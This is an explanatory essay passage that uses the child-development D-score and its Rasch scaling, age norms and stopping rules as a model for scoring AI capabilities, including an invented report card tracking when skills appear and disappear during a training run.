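A list of skills is awkward for comparing hundreds of models or following progress over years. Researchers who study child development have a similar problem because they use many different tests. Their *D-score* (Developmental Score) places milestones from different tests on one Rasch scale.

van Buuren, Eekhout and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing comparability in early child development assessment with the D-score*, combined data on 66,075 children from more than 30 countries. The children had taken 18 tests with about 2,200 items in total. Many of the items described the same skill in different words. For example, one test asked whether a child "pulls to stand", while another also accepted trying to get to standing.

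Experts grouped similar items. The researchers then treated a group as one shared item only if pass rates rose with ability in nearly the same way on every version. These shared items link the tests, much as models tested on several benchmarks link the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index.

The links have to cover the whole scale. In the first version, no shared item covered the easiest milestones, and for babies under six months, scores from parents' answers did not match scores from direct testing. The researchers fixed this with new data from about 4,300 children who took both kinds of test, nearly all within two days. A scale for AI would likewise need results from weak, middling and strong models on the same tests.

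Epoch AI fixes its scale with two models, while the D-score uses two milestones: lifting the head to 45 degrees, with difficulty set at 20, and moving from lying to sitting, with difficulty set at 40.

In their earlier guide, van Buuren and colleagues calculate scores for two imaginary boys aged 15 months. David passes four milestones and has no result for a fifth, walking while holding on to furniture. Rob passes three and fails two. The calculation starts from a broad range of scores for children of that age and updates it after each result. David's missing result has no effect because it isn't counted as a failure. His passes have little effect because nearly all children his age pass these milestones. Rob's first failure lowers his score by 7.2 points.

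David ends with a D-score of 55.7 and Rob with 47.7. By the guide's Dutch norms, David is about 0.7 standard deviations above the middle for his age and Rob is about 1.9 below it. This age-adjusted figure is called the DAZ, or Development-for-Age Z-score. New norms would change a child's DAZ but leave the D-score almost the same. An AI scale could separate ability from norms in the same way, so that a model's score would not fall every time a stronger model came out.

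WHO's *Global Scales for Early Development (GSED)*, launched in 2023, use the D-score for children under three. Parents answer questions for the short form, and an examiner gives the child tasks for the long form. *GSED Core Model* (2026) draws on data from seven sites. According to *Protocol for validation of the Global Scales for Early Development (GSED)*, items on behavioural problems are left off the scale and go on a separate form because they don't follow an age order.

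WHO intends the scores for comparing groups, not for screening or diagnosing individual children. Scores for models warrant at least as much care. In the invented data, C and G would get identical Rasch scores because they took the same five items and passed the same number, even though only G can cross-check and only C can calculate.

The D-score also fits well partly because the researchers kept only 818 of about 2,200 items and, in the first study, removed 2.2% of the records because the answers were too inconsistent. This is reasonable when comparing countries, but an evaluator can't discard a model for failing easy tasks and passing hard ones, since that may be the model that most needs attention. Van Buuren and colleagues acknowledge that the score may be less informative for children with disabilities, who may have unusual patterns of passes and fails.

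Their check that one scale is enough is also weaker than it looks. They estimated item difficulties separately for language, large movements and fine movements, and compared these with the difficulties on the combined scale. The correlations were .98 or higher, but the items range from newborn skills to those of three-year-olds, and such a wide range inflates correlations. Nor does the check show that a child who is ahead in movement is ahead in language.

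The GSED long form has a stopping rule like the one in ChildAgentEval. According to *Do Playful Parenting Programs Implemented at Scale Improve Caregiver Practices*, the examiner starts at an item chosen for the child's age and stops once the child fails four items in a row. If an AI scale used this rule, four consecutive items that required vision could end the test before a model with poor vision reached the programming items.

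### A report card for a training run

The ten finished models can help determine the order of the skills but not their timing, because they have no shared measure of time. Suppose the company fine-tunes one small model 60 times with the same recipe, changing only the random seed. It can then measure time in training steps.

The evaluator tests each run every 100 steps and counts a skill as reached at the first of three passes in a row, a rule close to one that Liu and colleagues tried. Sixty runs are too few to estimate a full window of achievement, so the evaluator leaves out the three fastest and three slowest runs for each skill and reports the range of the other 54. This is the report card for a new run at step 2,000, again with invented numbers:

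| Skill | Usual range in steps | Results of the new run | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Present before step 0 | Passed every test | Present |
| Calculate | 400–900 | Failed every test | Late |
| Search | 500–1,100 | Passed from 700 to 1,500, then failed every test | Reached at 700, now lost |
| Cross-check | 1,500–2,600 | Failed every test | Not reached, still within the usual range |
| Analyse | 1,800–3,200 | The folder did not load | No result |

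The report card includes each skill's latest result, so it shows that the model learned search on time but has since lost the skill. The developer could go back to the copy saved at step 1,500, confirm that it passes fresh search tasks, and look at what the model trained on afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks similarly, to monitor whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule.

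A late skill is weaker evidence of a fault. For each skill, 3 of the 60 earlier runs were slower than the usual range. If the delays were independent, about 19% of normal runs would be late on at least one of the four timed skills. One late skill might therefore justify checking the training logs, and a late skill together with a lost one might justify pausing the run.

Those responses depend on how much would be lost by a pause or a wasted run, which the norms don't include. The D-score cut-off is likewise chosen separately from the scale. *Exploring the Effects of Environmental Factors on the Development* divided Dutch children at a DAZ of −1 to define a group with relatively low scores. About 16% of children in the general population fall below that line. A clinic with few specialists might choose −2, which about 2% fall below, without changing any child's score.

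A company that wants the agent to prepare its accounts would need a different threshold, perhaps 99% accuracy on "calculate", regardless of when the model learned it.

The evidence doesn't justify filling in the missing result for analyse as a fail, even though the new model currently fails both calculate and search. Only three of the ten finished models lacked calculate or search, which is far too few to rule out exceptions. The new model might pass analyse by using a spreadsheet or some shortcut that the evaluator hasn't thought of. Some of the composites that Liu and colleagues tested emerged before their supposed parts.

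For an office task, a wrong guess would probably do little harm. But if the last skill on the list were breaking into a company's network, an evaluator who skipped the test might approve a dangerous model. The order can help evaluators decide which test to run first, but a dangerous skill needs its own test even when the model fails every skill before it.
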